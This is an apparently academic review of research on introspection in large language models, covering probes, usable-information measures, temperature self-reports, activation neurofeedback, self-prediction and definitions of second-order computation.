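Researchers who train probes ran into the same difficulty years earlier. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence. Their proof assumes that no two sentences produce the same vectors, so that someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence. (Labels computed from hidden states don't need this assumption. Pimentel and colleagues do, because their labels come from human annotators.)

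They concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, since it gives the best estimate of the information. Others had preferred simple probes because they thought a complex one might learn the task instead of revealing what the vectors encode. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, since there is no such difference in terms of mutual information. They did accept that a network might make information easier to extract, and asked for a rigorous definition of ease. Their measurements show why one is needed. In Turkish, BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while vectors that ignored context left only 0.23. Context can't increase this uncertainty in theory, but the probes had a limited amount of data to learn from.

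The best input-only classifier reruns the model, so it is never wrong. Following the advice to use the best classifier when testing for introspection would therefore have the odd result that nothing about a fixed model's response to a text is privileged.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that avoids this. They choose a family of functions, *V*, that the observer may use to turn an input into a probability for each label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any function in the family achieves, and the usable information is the reduction compared with having no input:

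$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V}\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If *V* contains every function, this measure is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ greatly, as in Xu and colleagues' example of intercepted encrypted messages. In the ordinary sense, the messages contain all the information in the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost none of it. Decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because the processing adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use. A recent application, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), calls the measure "observer-relative".

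In the parity example, if *V* is the family of logistic classifiers, the usable information is 0 bits from the input and 1 bit from the hidden unit, as one would want. Replacing *I* with *I_V* makes the May condition consistent.

This standard also makes privilege very common, because anything the network can compute and the observer can't becomes privileged. For example, the reviews "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" contain the same words, so a linear classifier on averaged word embeddings has to give them the same sentiment label. A classifier on a transformer's hidden states can easily separate them. The sentiment label therefore counts as privileged, although sentiment analysis was supposed to be the clear case of a task that has nothing to do with introspection.

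Singh and colleagues use a linear probe on averaged input embeddings as one of their baselines for activation-derived labels. A weak classifier is enough for their purposes, because if it can predict a label from the words, the label is recoverable from the input. If it fails, that shows only that the label is not a simple function of the words.

There is a further problem with comparing the two scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a representation could encode only the parts of speech that a word's identity leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. It would score worse than the bare word, because most words aren't ambiguous, and yet it would contain exactly what the bare word lacks. Their solution is to train one probe on the baseline *B* alone and another on the baseline and the representation together,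 and to measure the difference:

$$I_V(h(t) \to y \mid B) = H_V(y \mid B) - H_V(y \mid B, h(t))$$

With this method, they found that part-of-speech information not available from the word alone lasted into deeper layers of two language models than the simple comparison had suggested.

The same correction would apply to a model's self-reports. Suppose an input-only classifier labels 80 of 100 sentences correctly and the model only 70, but the model's 70 include all 20 that the classifier got wrong. The two agree on 50 sentences and are always right there. On the other 50, the classifier is right 60% of the time. If the two labels are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both, the classifier's answers alone provide 0.28 bits of information per sentence about the correct label, and both sets of answers together provide 0.51, so the model's reports add information that the classifier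 missed. A baseline that matches or beats a model shows that the model's accuracy does not require privileged access, but showing that the model has no such access would also require checking which sentences each gets right.

### Temperature and the cost of finding out

One could also try to define introspection without an outsider, as Comșa and Shanahan do in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Their lightweight definition, described earlier, requires only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause it. They call it lightweight because it does not require direct or privileged access. It matches accounts of human introspection on which people understand themselves with the same theory of mind they apply to others.

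Their main example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The program divides every logit by the temperature *T* before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the favored one has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1. That probability rises to 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.79 at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text stranger and less predictable.

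When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge the temperature from the sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. They count these answers as introspection because the temperature affected the answer through the sentence. When a later Gemini model wrote a poem and claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it, they attributed the claim to imitation of human writers. They offered these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often the temperature reports were right.

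*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* gives a counterexample to the lightweight definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and says they have a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, by way of the thermometer, so it meets the definition. But nobody would call it introspection, since the experimenter could have read the thermometer just as well.

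Song and colleagues therefore bring back the comparison with an outsider. They require a system to be more reliable about its own states than a third party who uses no more computation and has no special knowledge of the situation. Their reason is practical. Self-reports would be valuable if they let people do without external evaluators, but a report doesn't help with that if an evaluator could match it using no more computation.

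They then tested whether the temperature reports were accurate, in a first study with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 runs per model. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The answers evidently depended on the style of the sentence, which usually varies with temperature but doesn't have to.

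In the second study, Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own temperature. They gave all four models each sentence written at a temperature of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, along with a description of its prompt. A model with such access should have judged its own sentences better than another model could. None did, and accuracy was no better than chance, both when models reflected on their own sentences as they wrote them and when they judged sentences afterwards.

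This is good evidence against the temperature reports, but a weaker test of the difference between the two definitions. All the models performed at chance, so none could show an advantage, and the result can't distinguish a lack of privileged access from a lack of any access. Reports at chance level hardly meet the lightweight definition either, since it requires accuracy. The comparison was also uneven, because the models that judged finished sentences ran at temperature 0, whereas those that reflected on their own sentences had to answer at the temperature in question, which made their answers noisier.

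Temperature is an unpromising source of private information because it acts after the output head, so it can affect later hidden states only through the words the model has already written. Comșa and Shanahan also say that the causal connection runs through the text. The hidden states therefore contain no more information about the temperature than the text does, by the data-processing inequality. A model could still find this information easier to use in its own text than another model would. The best clue to temperature is how often the model that wrote the text chose words to which it assigned low probability. That model computes those probabilities anyway, while another model would have to estimate them. Nothing in the results suggests that these four models used this advantage.

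The definition based on computation handles the thermometer well, but what it implies for hidden states depends on which computation one counts. If the head that reads the third number in the film-review example were attached to a full-sized model, the reading would take one multiplication, but producing the hidden state would take billions of operations. If the total counts, an outsider with a copy of the model can run it, read the same number and match the head exactly, so the head isn't introspecting. If only the extra computation counts, the head is introspecting, because it needs just one multiplication while the outsider has to run the whole model first. Song and colleagues could rule out the copy by treating the weights as "special knowledge", but then they would again be comparing the head with an observer who lacks the weights. They seem to mean the extra computation, since they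 say that a model would be introspecting if it inferred its temperature from internal configurations that an outsider could determine only with a computationally intensive probe. On that reading, almost any accurate readout of a model's own hidden state would count as introspection.

### Cheap access to one neuron

Song and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote, where they consider a model with a shortcut that finds the value of a single neuron very efficiently. The model would meet their definition, but they say that intuitively it would not be introspecting, plausibly because the state is too "low level". They add that one could easily amend the definition to exclude such states.

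The head that reads the third number is a shortcut of exactly this type, so the footnote includes a partial concession to Singh and colleagues' objection. A system can have access to one of its own states that is reliable, privileged and takes little computation, without introspecting. Song and colleagues think the missing element is a suitable state to report on, while Singh and colleagues think it is a suitable way of producing the report.

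The amendment may be harder to write than the footnote suggests. Counting neurons won't work, because the count depends on the choice of coordinates. The film review's hidden state was (2, −1, 0.5). We can keep the second number and replace the first and third with their sum and their difference (third minus first), each divided by √2, which gives (1.77, −1, −1.06). If the model's weights are adjusted to match, all its outputs stay the same. But the head that reports the old third number now has to read two neurons instead of one, adding their values and dividing by √2. It would be strange if this change of coordinates turned a shortcut into introspection.

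"Low level" more likely means that the state plays no role that anyone would describe in psychological terms. That would exclude the third number, which corresponds to nothing in the review, but not the first, which tracks how favorable the review is. Suppose an engineer has the sentiment head print "I represent this review as favorable" whenever its score is positive. The report is now about a suitable state, and access to that state takes as little computation as before, so the report would meet the amended definition if only the extra computation counts. Singh and colleagues would still reject it, because the head does the same arithmetic as when it printed "positive".

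The definitions also differ in the other direction. Suppose a model detects that a single neuron has an abnormal value, represents this as a fault in its own processing and rechecks its answer as a result. The amended definition would exclude this case because the state is only one neuron. On Singh and colleagues' view, it would be a much better candidate for introspection than the head that prints "I represent this review as favorable".

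## Experiments that look for privileged access

What an experiment shows about privileged access depends on which outside observer the experimenters compare with the model. When Ji-An and colleagues asked models to label sentences by their own activations, they compared the models only with an observer that could see every activation. This comparison couldn't show whether the task required privileged access, because it didn't test how well an observer that sees only the words would do. Later experiments have either added such an observer or changed the task so that the words would help little.

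### Labels that the words give away

Ji-An and colleagues used 600 sentences from the ETHICS dataset to find directions in the hidden states and another 600 to test the models' reports. The models became more accurate with more labeled examples in the prompt. They did best on the direction that a logistic regression learned from the dataset's moral labels. Among the principal components, they did better on the early ones, along which the hidden states vary most, than on late ones such as the 512th. The researchers concluded that a model can monitor a small part of its activations, which they called its "metacognitive space".

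The same pattern would appear if the models were guessing from the words. Sentences about loving and hating a baby differ in an obvious way, and the moral direction mostly follows that difference. A direction along which sentences vary a lot probably follows something easy to notice too, such as topic or length, while the 512th component may follow something no reader would notice. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning.

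Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. For the moral direction, they used the random-relabeling control mentioned earlier, with 900 ETHICS sentences. The probe learned a direction unrelated to morality, but a model that could read its own activations along any direction could in principle still have predicted the resulting labels. In Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell almost to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

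The drop shows that the original accuracy depended on what the sentences meant. It is weaker evidence that the models lack access to their states, because the shuffled label would be hard to learn even for an observer who could see those states in full. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 numbers that vary independently and by the same amount. An observer sees all of them for 400 labeled sentences and estimates the direction by subtracting one group's average from the other's. This observer would label only about 58% of new sentences correctly. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so the figure for them could be quite different.

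After a reviewer raised a related problem, Singh and colleagues repeated the control on a Qwen model that accepts much longer prompts, using more examples than its hidden states have dimensions. With equal numbers of examples and dimensions, the observer described above would be right about 71% of the time. The Qwen model's accuracy on the shuffled label was still low. A shortage of examples is therefore a less likely explanation for the failure, although a model might also have trouble using thousands of them. Models may still be able to monitor meaningful directions but not arbitrary ones, which is roughly what Ji-An and colleagues believe.

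The second control tests directions that the models could report. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the principal-component labels from the average of a sentence's input embeddings, which reflects the words in the sentence but not how the model processed them. With 100 to 400 training sentences, as many as the model had in its prompt, the probes matched or beat the accuracy of the model's own reports. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they predicted the first-component labels almost perfectly. A model can therefore reach this accuracy without privileged access. Determining whether it used any would require the sentence-by-sentence comparison described earlier, because a probe and a model can have the same overall accuracy but make errors on different sentences.

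It is also unclear which hidden states the report concerns. A sentence's hidden states depend on everything before it in the prompt, so a new sentence that follows a hundred labeled ones has different states than it would alone. Ji-An and colleagues use notation that ties the recorded states to the prompt, which suggests that they measured the states there. Singh and colleagues, however, describe the test as a fresh run, and in their replication they computed the labels for 500 sentences before building any prompts.

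If the labels come from a separate run, the model is reporting on a state it may not be in. It could still do well, because the sentence probably has a similar effect in both runs. Similarly, a person might say how a joke struck them last week by noticing how it strikes them now. But that would mean inferring an earlier state from a present one, and even a perfect monitor of the present state would sometimes get the earlier one wrong.

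### Belief dominance

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a label less closely tied to the wording of the text. They gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. For example, they told a model that George Auriol worked in London, then asked where he worked, when the correct answer is Paris. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, and the label was how strongly its hidden states represented each city during that reasoning.

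To measure this, the researchers took hidden states from the model's response and inserted each one into an unrelated prompt, at a point where the model would go on to describe whatever the inserted state stood for. If a description mentioned London, they counted that state as encoding London. The "belief dominance" of an answer *b* is the fraction of states that encode it:

$$BD(b) = \frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\psi(h_i^l,\, b)$$

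Here *N* is the number of token positions, *L* is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the description mentions *b* and 0 otherwise. With 50 positions and 20 layers there are 1,000 states, so if the descriptions of 250 of them mention London, London's belief dominance is 0.25. A high score doesn't necessarily show belief, because a state can encode London without the model believing that Auriol worked there.

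The researchers then sorted the scores into low, middle and high. They gave the model 30 questions with their labels and asked it to label others. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Singh and colleagues compared the published results with linear probes that received only the input embeddings of two names. One probe received the question's subject and the false answer (George Auriol and London), and the other received the true and false answers (Paris and London). Neither received the question or the false claim.

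| Model | Answer whose dominance is the label | Model's own report | Probe on subject and false answer | Probe on true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | True | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | False | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | True | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | False | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well in every case, so someone with enough labeled examples can predict the labels this well from two names. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names' frequency explains much of this, since models recall facts about common names more reliably and are less likely to change those answers when challenged. The probes learned from 450 examples while the models had only 30, so the table doesn't show which would learn faster from the same data.

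In this experiment, the label comes from a different run from the report. The model produced the relevant states while reasoning to an answer, but in the test it gives a number without reasoning, so most of the states the label describes don't exist when it reports. The report is closer to a forecast of how the model's reasoning would go than to an observation of anything happening in the model.

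A forecast can still draw on privileged access. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested for this by having Llama and Gemma each predict its own labels and the other's. Because the two models' labels usually agreed, the researchers used the 356 of 1,000 cases in which Gemma's scores were strongly lopsided and Llama's were not. Each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. This is better evidence of privileged access than accuracy alone, because both models saw the same text. But given how the cases were chosen, each model could also do better on its own labels without drawing on anything about the particular question, if Gemma tended to guess extreme levels and Llama moderate ones.

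Even if the advantage is real, it could come from each model's familiarity with the names. Someone who doesn't recognize the name "George Auriol" can predict that a confident claim about him will sway them, while someone else might know him well. Each has information the other lacks, but both get it by thinking about Auriol. Similarly, a model's ordinary processing of the name could lead to the right label without representing the model's own states.

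Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also kept the text fixed and injected a hidden state that encoded the false answer. Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and Llama did so in 24%, up from 7%. Across both models and both labels, the reports moved an average of 0.52 levels in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 when the researchers injected a state for an unrelated name. So the reports depend on the content of the hidden states even when the text is fixed.

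A sentiment classifier would also change its answer if someone altered the state it reads. A model that judged dominance from the two names would be affected too, because injecting "London" strengthens one of the names in the input to that judgment. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary downstream computation could explain the shift. They add that they chose the injected states with the same method that defines the labels, so the intervention and the measurement are not independent.

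Finally, they looked for signs that a model uses information about its own conflicts. They told Llama to trust either the user or its own knowledge, and selected cases in which it had given the answer it knew. Then, throughout its response, they injected states that encoded both answers. The answer flipped in 10.3% of responses when Llama had been told to trust the user, and in 1.4% when it had been told to trust its own knowledge. They interpret this as evidence that the model tracks the conflict and responds by deferring to the instruction. A simpler explanation is that an instruction has more effect when two answers are almost equally strong. The instruction could then determine the answer even if nothing in the model represented the conflict.

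### Hiding the target

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to remove textual clues by asking models to control a state instead of reporting it. Ji-An and colleagues had already tested control in two ways. In the first, they asked models to write a new sentence in the style of one label, and the hidden states for that sentence moved in the right direction. This is unsurprising, since a model that has seen kind sentences labeled 1 can write another kind sentence. In the second, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the effect was much smaller. *In-Context Neurofeedback* argues that even this smaller effect may not require privileged access. After reading the examples, a model may prepare to write something kind, and this preparation could show in its hidden states even though the experimenters have replaced its words.

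*In-Context Neurofeedback* therefore used no examples. The researchers told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score, without saying what the score measured. In some sessions the score rose with the output of a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. In others it fell as the output rose, and in a third set it was random. The text gave no direct indication of which feature the probe measured, but a model that could relate the scores to its own hidden states might discover it.

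The researchers tested four models on three datasets, at five depths and with two measures, for a total of 120 settings. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in the intended direction in 45 settings. All the effects were small (below 0.5 standard deviations for the probe output). Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 and truth for only 8. The Qwen model with 8 billion parameters showed an effect in 19 of its 30 settings, and the one with 32 billion in only 6. The researchers concluded that the models do not control their states reliably, but noted that failing this test does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

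Control is only one possible explanation for the forty-five significant results. The scores are part of the text the model reads, so they could also affect its hidden states. In the sentiment sessions plotted turn by turn, the probe output rose under all three kinds of feedback. This rise would have improved the scores when the rules rewarded positive sentiment and lowered them when the rules rewarded negative sentiment, so the first conversation would have read like a success and the second like a failure. If a run of good scores makes a model's hidden states more positive, as good news in a text might, the two conditions would separate just as they would if the model were controlling its hidden states. This could also be why sentiment produced the most positive results.

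In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) used scores less open to this problem. Only 6 of their 42 readouts measured a concept such as sentiment. The others included random directions among the less prominent principal components, directions that a separate sentence encoder could not reconstruct from the words, and measures of how sharply the hidden states change from one token to the next. They asked models to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others, and ran matching sessions with random scores.

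In the first experiment, one model wrote sentences, and the activations of either that model or another determined the score. Five models took both roles in every combination, over 168,000 sessions. If a model can use its own activations to choose sentences, it should do especially well when those activations determine the score. By the 20th turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. The other three models had moved their own scores by no more than a point in either direction.

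Gemma is also good at moving other models' scores, so the 24 points must be compared with a baseline. Baldelli and colleagues used the pairs in which one model wrote and a different model was scored to estimate how effective each model is as a writer and how easily its scores move. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, Gemma's writing adds 14, and scores based on Gemma's activations move 3 points more than average. One would then expect Gemma to move its own scores by 22 points, and only a larger effect would suggest that it had used its own activations. In the real data, no model moved its own scores significantly more than expected. The writers had evidently learned from the feedback which sentences worked, even though the researchers had designed most of the readouts to be hard to guess.

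The second experiment placed a fixed sentence in the model's reply at every turn, so the model wrote nothing. By turn 30, Qwen3.5-27B's scores differed by 1.8 points between sessions where the researchers asked for a higher score and sessions where they asked for a lower one. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B, and it stayed within 0.2 points of zero for the other seven models. Telling the two Qwen models how the researchers computed the score did not change their gaps, but Gemma showed a gap by turn 30 only when it had this information.

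This is fairly good evidence that the Qwen models have access, though of a very slight kind, because their states responded to feedback about directions that the words did not reveal. Baldelli and colleagues caution that random scores might affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower them, which could produce part of the gap.

They also say that they don't test for second-order computation, and ordinary in-context learning could produce the effect. Each repetition of the sentence leaves hidden states in the context, followed by a score, and later positions can attend to both. A model could combine these much as it does when it learns any other label from examples, and its next states might shift toward those with better scores. The feedback would then change the model's states without the model representing them as its own.

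### Predicting one's own answers

The evidence for privileged access is stronger when the question is about a model's behavior. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which are now well behind the best. They trained each model to answer questions, without writing out any reasoning, about what it would do in a hypothetical situation, such as whether it would choose the short-term or the long-term option. They also trained other models on records of the first model's behavior, then tested all the models on new kinds of question.

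Every model predicted its own behavior better than the other models did. Llama 3 70B had a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Giving the outside model more data about the other model's behavior stopped helping beyond a certain point. The questions addressed the outside models as "you" even when the right answer concerned another model. This may have hurt their performance, but Binder and colleagues had not tested whether it did.

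In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to behave differently in one set of situations, which also changed its behavior in others. The model's predictions of its own behavior in those other situations changed to match. This would be surprising if it had only memorized a description of its old behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Suppose someone asks a model for the third letter of the word it would give to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would say "Honduras", it can compute that word internally and then find the third letter, "n". A model that would say "Ghana" will tend to answer "a". Each model has an advantage in predicting itself because the first step uses the same weights that would produce its actual answer. This also explains why the models' predictions changed to match when their behavior changed.

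Readers of the summary objected that this is only two-step reasoning. A trained model might learn to ignore the hypothetical and treat the question as "What is the third letter of the next country on this list?" Models can already name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which isn't considered introspection. Another reader pointed out that a linear regression fitted to half of a dataset may predict a linear regression fitted to the other half better than a logistic regression does, even though linear regression isn't introspective.

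Binder and colleagues replied that two capable models will agree about the president's mother but not about how each would continue the list. This is a good reason to say the model has privileged access, at least compared with the outsiders in the experiment. (An exact copy of the model would do just as well as the original.) But it doesn't answer the objection about how the model arrives at its report. In the simulation, the model represents countries and then letters. It never needs to represent "Honduras" as its own answer, just as a person can say how they would answer a question about Lincoln by thinking only about Lincoln. Singh and colleagues therefore hold that self-simulation meets the condition of privileged access but not that of second-order computation.

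Binder and colleagues think that a model can learn something about itself even from a simple simulation. A person might learn about their own values by imagining what they would do in a moral dilemma, and a model might learn that it favors wealth by working out which option it would choose. But this is second-order only if the model goes on from "the profitable option is better" to "I favor profitable options", and the experiment doesn't show that it does. Each question is about a property of a single answer, and a model can reply correctly by inspecting that answer.

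### Preferences that nobody could guess

In self-prediction, the model can in effect rerun the process it is asked about. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Plunkett and others instead asked the model about the process itself. Singh and colleagues call this experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field and describe it as follows:

The researchers invented 100 characters, each shopping for something, such as a condo or a refrigerator. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices that followed from these weights, without showing them the weights. The weights that best explained the two models' new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

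The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave to each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their own choices. The answers correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, which is well above zero but far from complete self-knowledge. Without the training, the original models' answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a refrigerator can't explain the result.

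Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters that the examples had not covered. It also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. For choices that appeared in none of the training, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other, so the models had apparently learned something about how to report preferences in general.

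This is good evidence of privileged access relative to an observer who sees only the conversation in which the model reports its weights, but it doesn't show that the model monitors how it makes a choice. Training might have given the model a tendency to choose quiet refrigerators for a certain character and, separately, a stored fact that this character cares about noise. When asked about the weights, the model could then recall that fact as it recalls the capital of France. Plunkett and others mention this possibility themselves. The second round of training could also fit this explanation, if it made models better at retrieving such facts.

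An experimenter could distinguish monitoring from recall of a stored fact by steering the model's hidden states during one choice so that noise stopped mattering. A model that monitored the choice could report that it had ignored noise this time, while one that recalled a stored fact would report that noise mattered as much as ever. The original experiment can't make this distinction, because it tests reports of stable preferences in a conversation where the model makes no choice. Atkinson and colleagues found shared components in models that reported accurately, which is evidence against entirely separate stores of information for choosing and reporting, but not against a single stored description used for both.

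### Explaining one's own activations

Singh and colleagues discuss two recent examples of training models to describe activations directly. Karvonen and others built "activation oracles", which receive a vector of activations and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Li and others trained models to describe their own internal features and which parts of the network influence which. In this line of work, models explain their own internals better than other models can, and researchers have concluded that the models have privileged access.

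Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model processes its activations in its own coordinates, and another model would first have to translate them. For example, the earlier change of coordinates turned the film review's hidden state from (2, −1, 0.5) into (1.77, −1, −1.06). A head that tests whether the third number is positive gives the right answer for the first vector but the wrong one for the second, although both represent the same review in equivalent models. One matrix multiplication would translate the second vector back into the original coordinates.

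In this example, the original model has a real advantage, but only because it already uses the coordinates in which the vectors are expressed. An outsider that could translate between the two coordinate systems would do just as well. Real models differ in more than their coordinates, so no translation between them would be perfect. A fairer comparison would be to train another model to translate the vectors before describing them, and then measure how much of the original model's advantage remains.

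Even an advantage that survived translation would not show that the model was monitoring itself. The experimenter records a vector in one run and inserts it into another, along with a question. In the second run, the vector is part of the input, much like a word, and a model that describes it correctly may be interpreting it as it would any text. The vector came from the same model, but the model doesn't have to represent that fact in the second run to describe the vector correctly. If the experimenter secretly inserted a suitably translated vector from another model, a system that merely decodes vectors would describe it just as readily.

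## What would make a computation second-order

A language model may use privileged access to predict its own answers, report its preferences or describe its activations without performing any second-order computation. How much this matters depends on what "second-order" means, and Singh and colleagues changed their definition between May and August 2026.

In May, Singh and colleagues defined a second-order process as one whose input is "a representation of another computation of the same system". Read literally, this definition covers nearly everything a transformer does. The 20th layer takes as input a vector that the first 19 layers produced. The sentiment head in the film-review example takes as input (2, −1, 0.5), which all the layers below it produced. Sentiment analysis would therefore be second-order, but the paper uses it as the standard example of a task that isn't introspective.

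The word "of" is ambiguous here, because a representation "of" a computation can be one that is about the computation or one that the computation produced. Another computation certainly produced the hidden state, but it doesn't follow that the hidden state is about that computation. The vector (2, −1, 0.5) seems to be about the review, if it is about anything.

The May version also required the second-order process to be distinct from first-order processing, with separable circuits and its own ways of failing. This doesn't fix the problem. Suppose one circuit in a model marks each word's part of speech, and another uses those marks to choose verb endings. An experimenter can disable the second circuit without affecting the marks, and it can fail on its own by putting the wrong ending on a correctly marked verb. Nobody would call this introspection. Requiring a distinct process also risks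 asking for something impossible, because a transformer has no machinery beyond its forward pass.

In August, Singh and colleagues redefined a second-order computation as one whose content concerns another state or process of the same system. They keep dissociation as a possible sign of such a computation. This seems to be what they meant all along, and it removes both problems. The circuit for verb endings is not second-order, even if it is separable, because it is about words. A second-order state could also arise in the same layers as the model's other computations.

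The drawback is that content is harder to identify than connections between components. An experimenter can trace which components take input from which others, and the May definition needed little more than that. But a list of activations doesn't show what any of them is about, and philosophers disagree about what would settle that question. Singh and colleagues offer no direct test.

### A rule that watches the length of a vector

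Singh and colleagues' rule from earlier, which prints "my activations were altered" when a vector's length passes a threshold, shows how much room there is between a correct report and second-order content. Length is also called the norm, so we can call the rule a norm detector. Here is what it does with a threshold of 3 and four hidden states:

| Hidden state | What happened | Length | Prints the sentence? |
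|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0.5) | Nothing | 2.3 | No |
| (2, 3, 0.5) | Someone added 4 to the second number | 3.6 | Yes |
| (−2, −1, 0.5) | Someone reversed the sign of the first number | 2.3 | No |
| (2.5, 2, 0.5) | Nothing; the model read a different review | 3.2 | Yes |

With (2, 3, 0.5), the alteration lengthened the vector, and the length triggered the sentence, which was true. A state of the model therefore caused a true report about the model. One such case shows very little, because a rule that printed the same sentence whenever the second number was positive would also have been right.

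Covariation is a stronger relation, because it holds across many cases. The detector's output covaries perfectly with whether the length is above 3. How well it covaries with alterations depends on how often runs are altered. Suppose it fires on 90% of altered runs and 1% of unaltered ones. If experimenters alter half of all runs, about 99% of the printed sentences are true. If they alter one run in a thousand, only about 8% are true, even though the detector is the same.

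The detector's internal signal can represent an alteration only if it could be wrong about one. If the signal means "altered", the detector misses the reversed sign and raises a false alarm on the second review. If it means "longer than 3", it is right in all four cases. The arithmetic is compatible with both readings. The printed words don't show which is correct either, since they get their meaning from English speakers. An engineer could replace them with "it is raining" without changing the rest of the circuit.

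Under the May definition, taken literally, the norm detector is second-order because its input is a vector that other computations produced. Under the August definition, whether the detector is second-order depends on what the signal means.

### Programs that describe themselves

Singh and colleagues compare introspection with reflection, which in programming means a program's ability to examine and change its own execution. Much of the theory comes from work on Lisp, a language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one Lisp program can easily take another as input. Smith (1984) argued in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that a reflective system needs more than the ability to refer to itself. It also needs an internal account of itself, a causal connection between that account and what the system is doing, and a vantage point from which to use the account.

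The causal connection has to run both ways. Smith gives the example of someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. They need a description of what they were doing when it capsized, and a general description of themselves as a canoeist would be useless. They also have to be able to get back in and paddle differently. A debugger has both connections, because it shows programmers the current state of a running program and lets them change that state.

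Smith designed a version of Lisp, called 3-Lisp, in which any program can inspect and change its own computation as it runs. At any point, the program can obtain structures describing its variables' values and what remains to be done with the current result. Suppose a program that averages lists is given an empty list and is about to divide by zero. A reflective program could obtain a description in which the count is 0 and the next step is a division, replace that step with one that returns "no data", and carry on. By contrast, an ordinary program might only print "error" whenever a result was too large.

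The comparison with Lisp clarifies the August definition. Every running Lisp program manipulates structures inside the machine, as every transformer layer manipulates hidden states, but only some of those structures describe the program's own execution. The norm detector is like the line that prints "error". It contains only a length and a threshold, with no description of the model's processing, and nothing leads from the sentence back to the state.

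3-Lisp is better taken as a clear case of self-description than as the minimum, because people can notice a headache without being able to do anything about it. Also, a transformer could only partly satisfy Smith's two-way requirement. If layer 20 formed a record of a fault, the layers above could use it at that position and at later ones, but layers 1 to 20 could respond to it only through the words the model went on to write.

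### What a state has to do to represent something

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, described the general problem as a "job-description challenge". Anyone who calls a physical state a representation must explain how it serves as one in the system. Saying what the state stands for doesn't meet the challenge, because that assumes it stands for something. Ramsey was particularly critical of what he called the receptor notion, under which a state is a representation because it responds reliably to some condition and then influences other states. He thought such states were better described as relay circuits.

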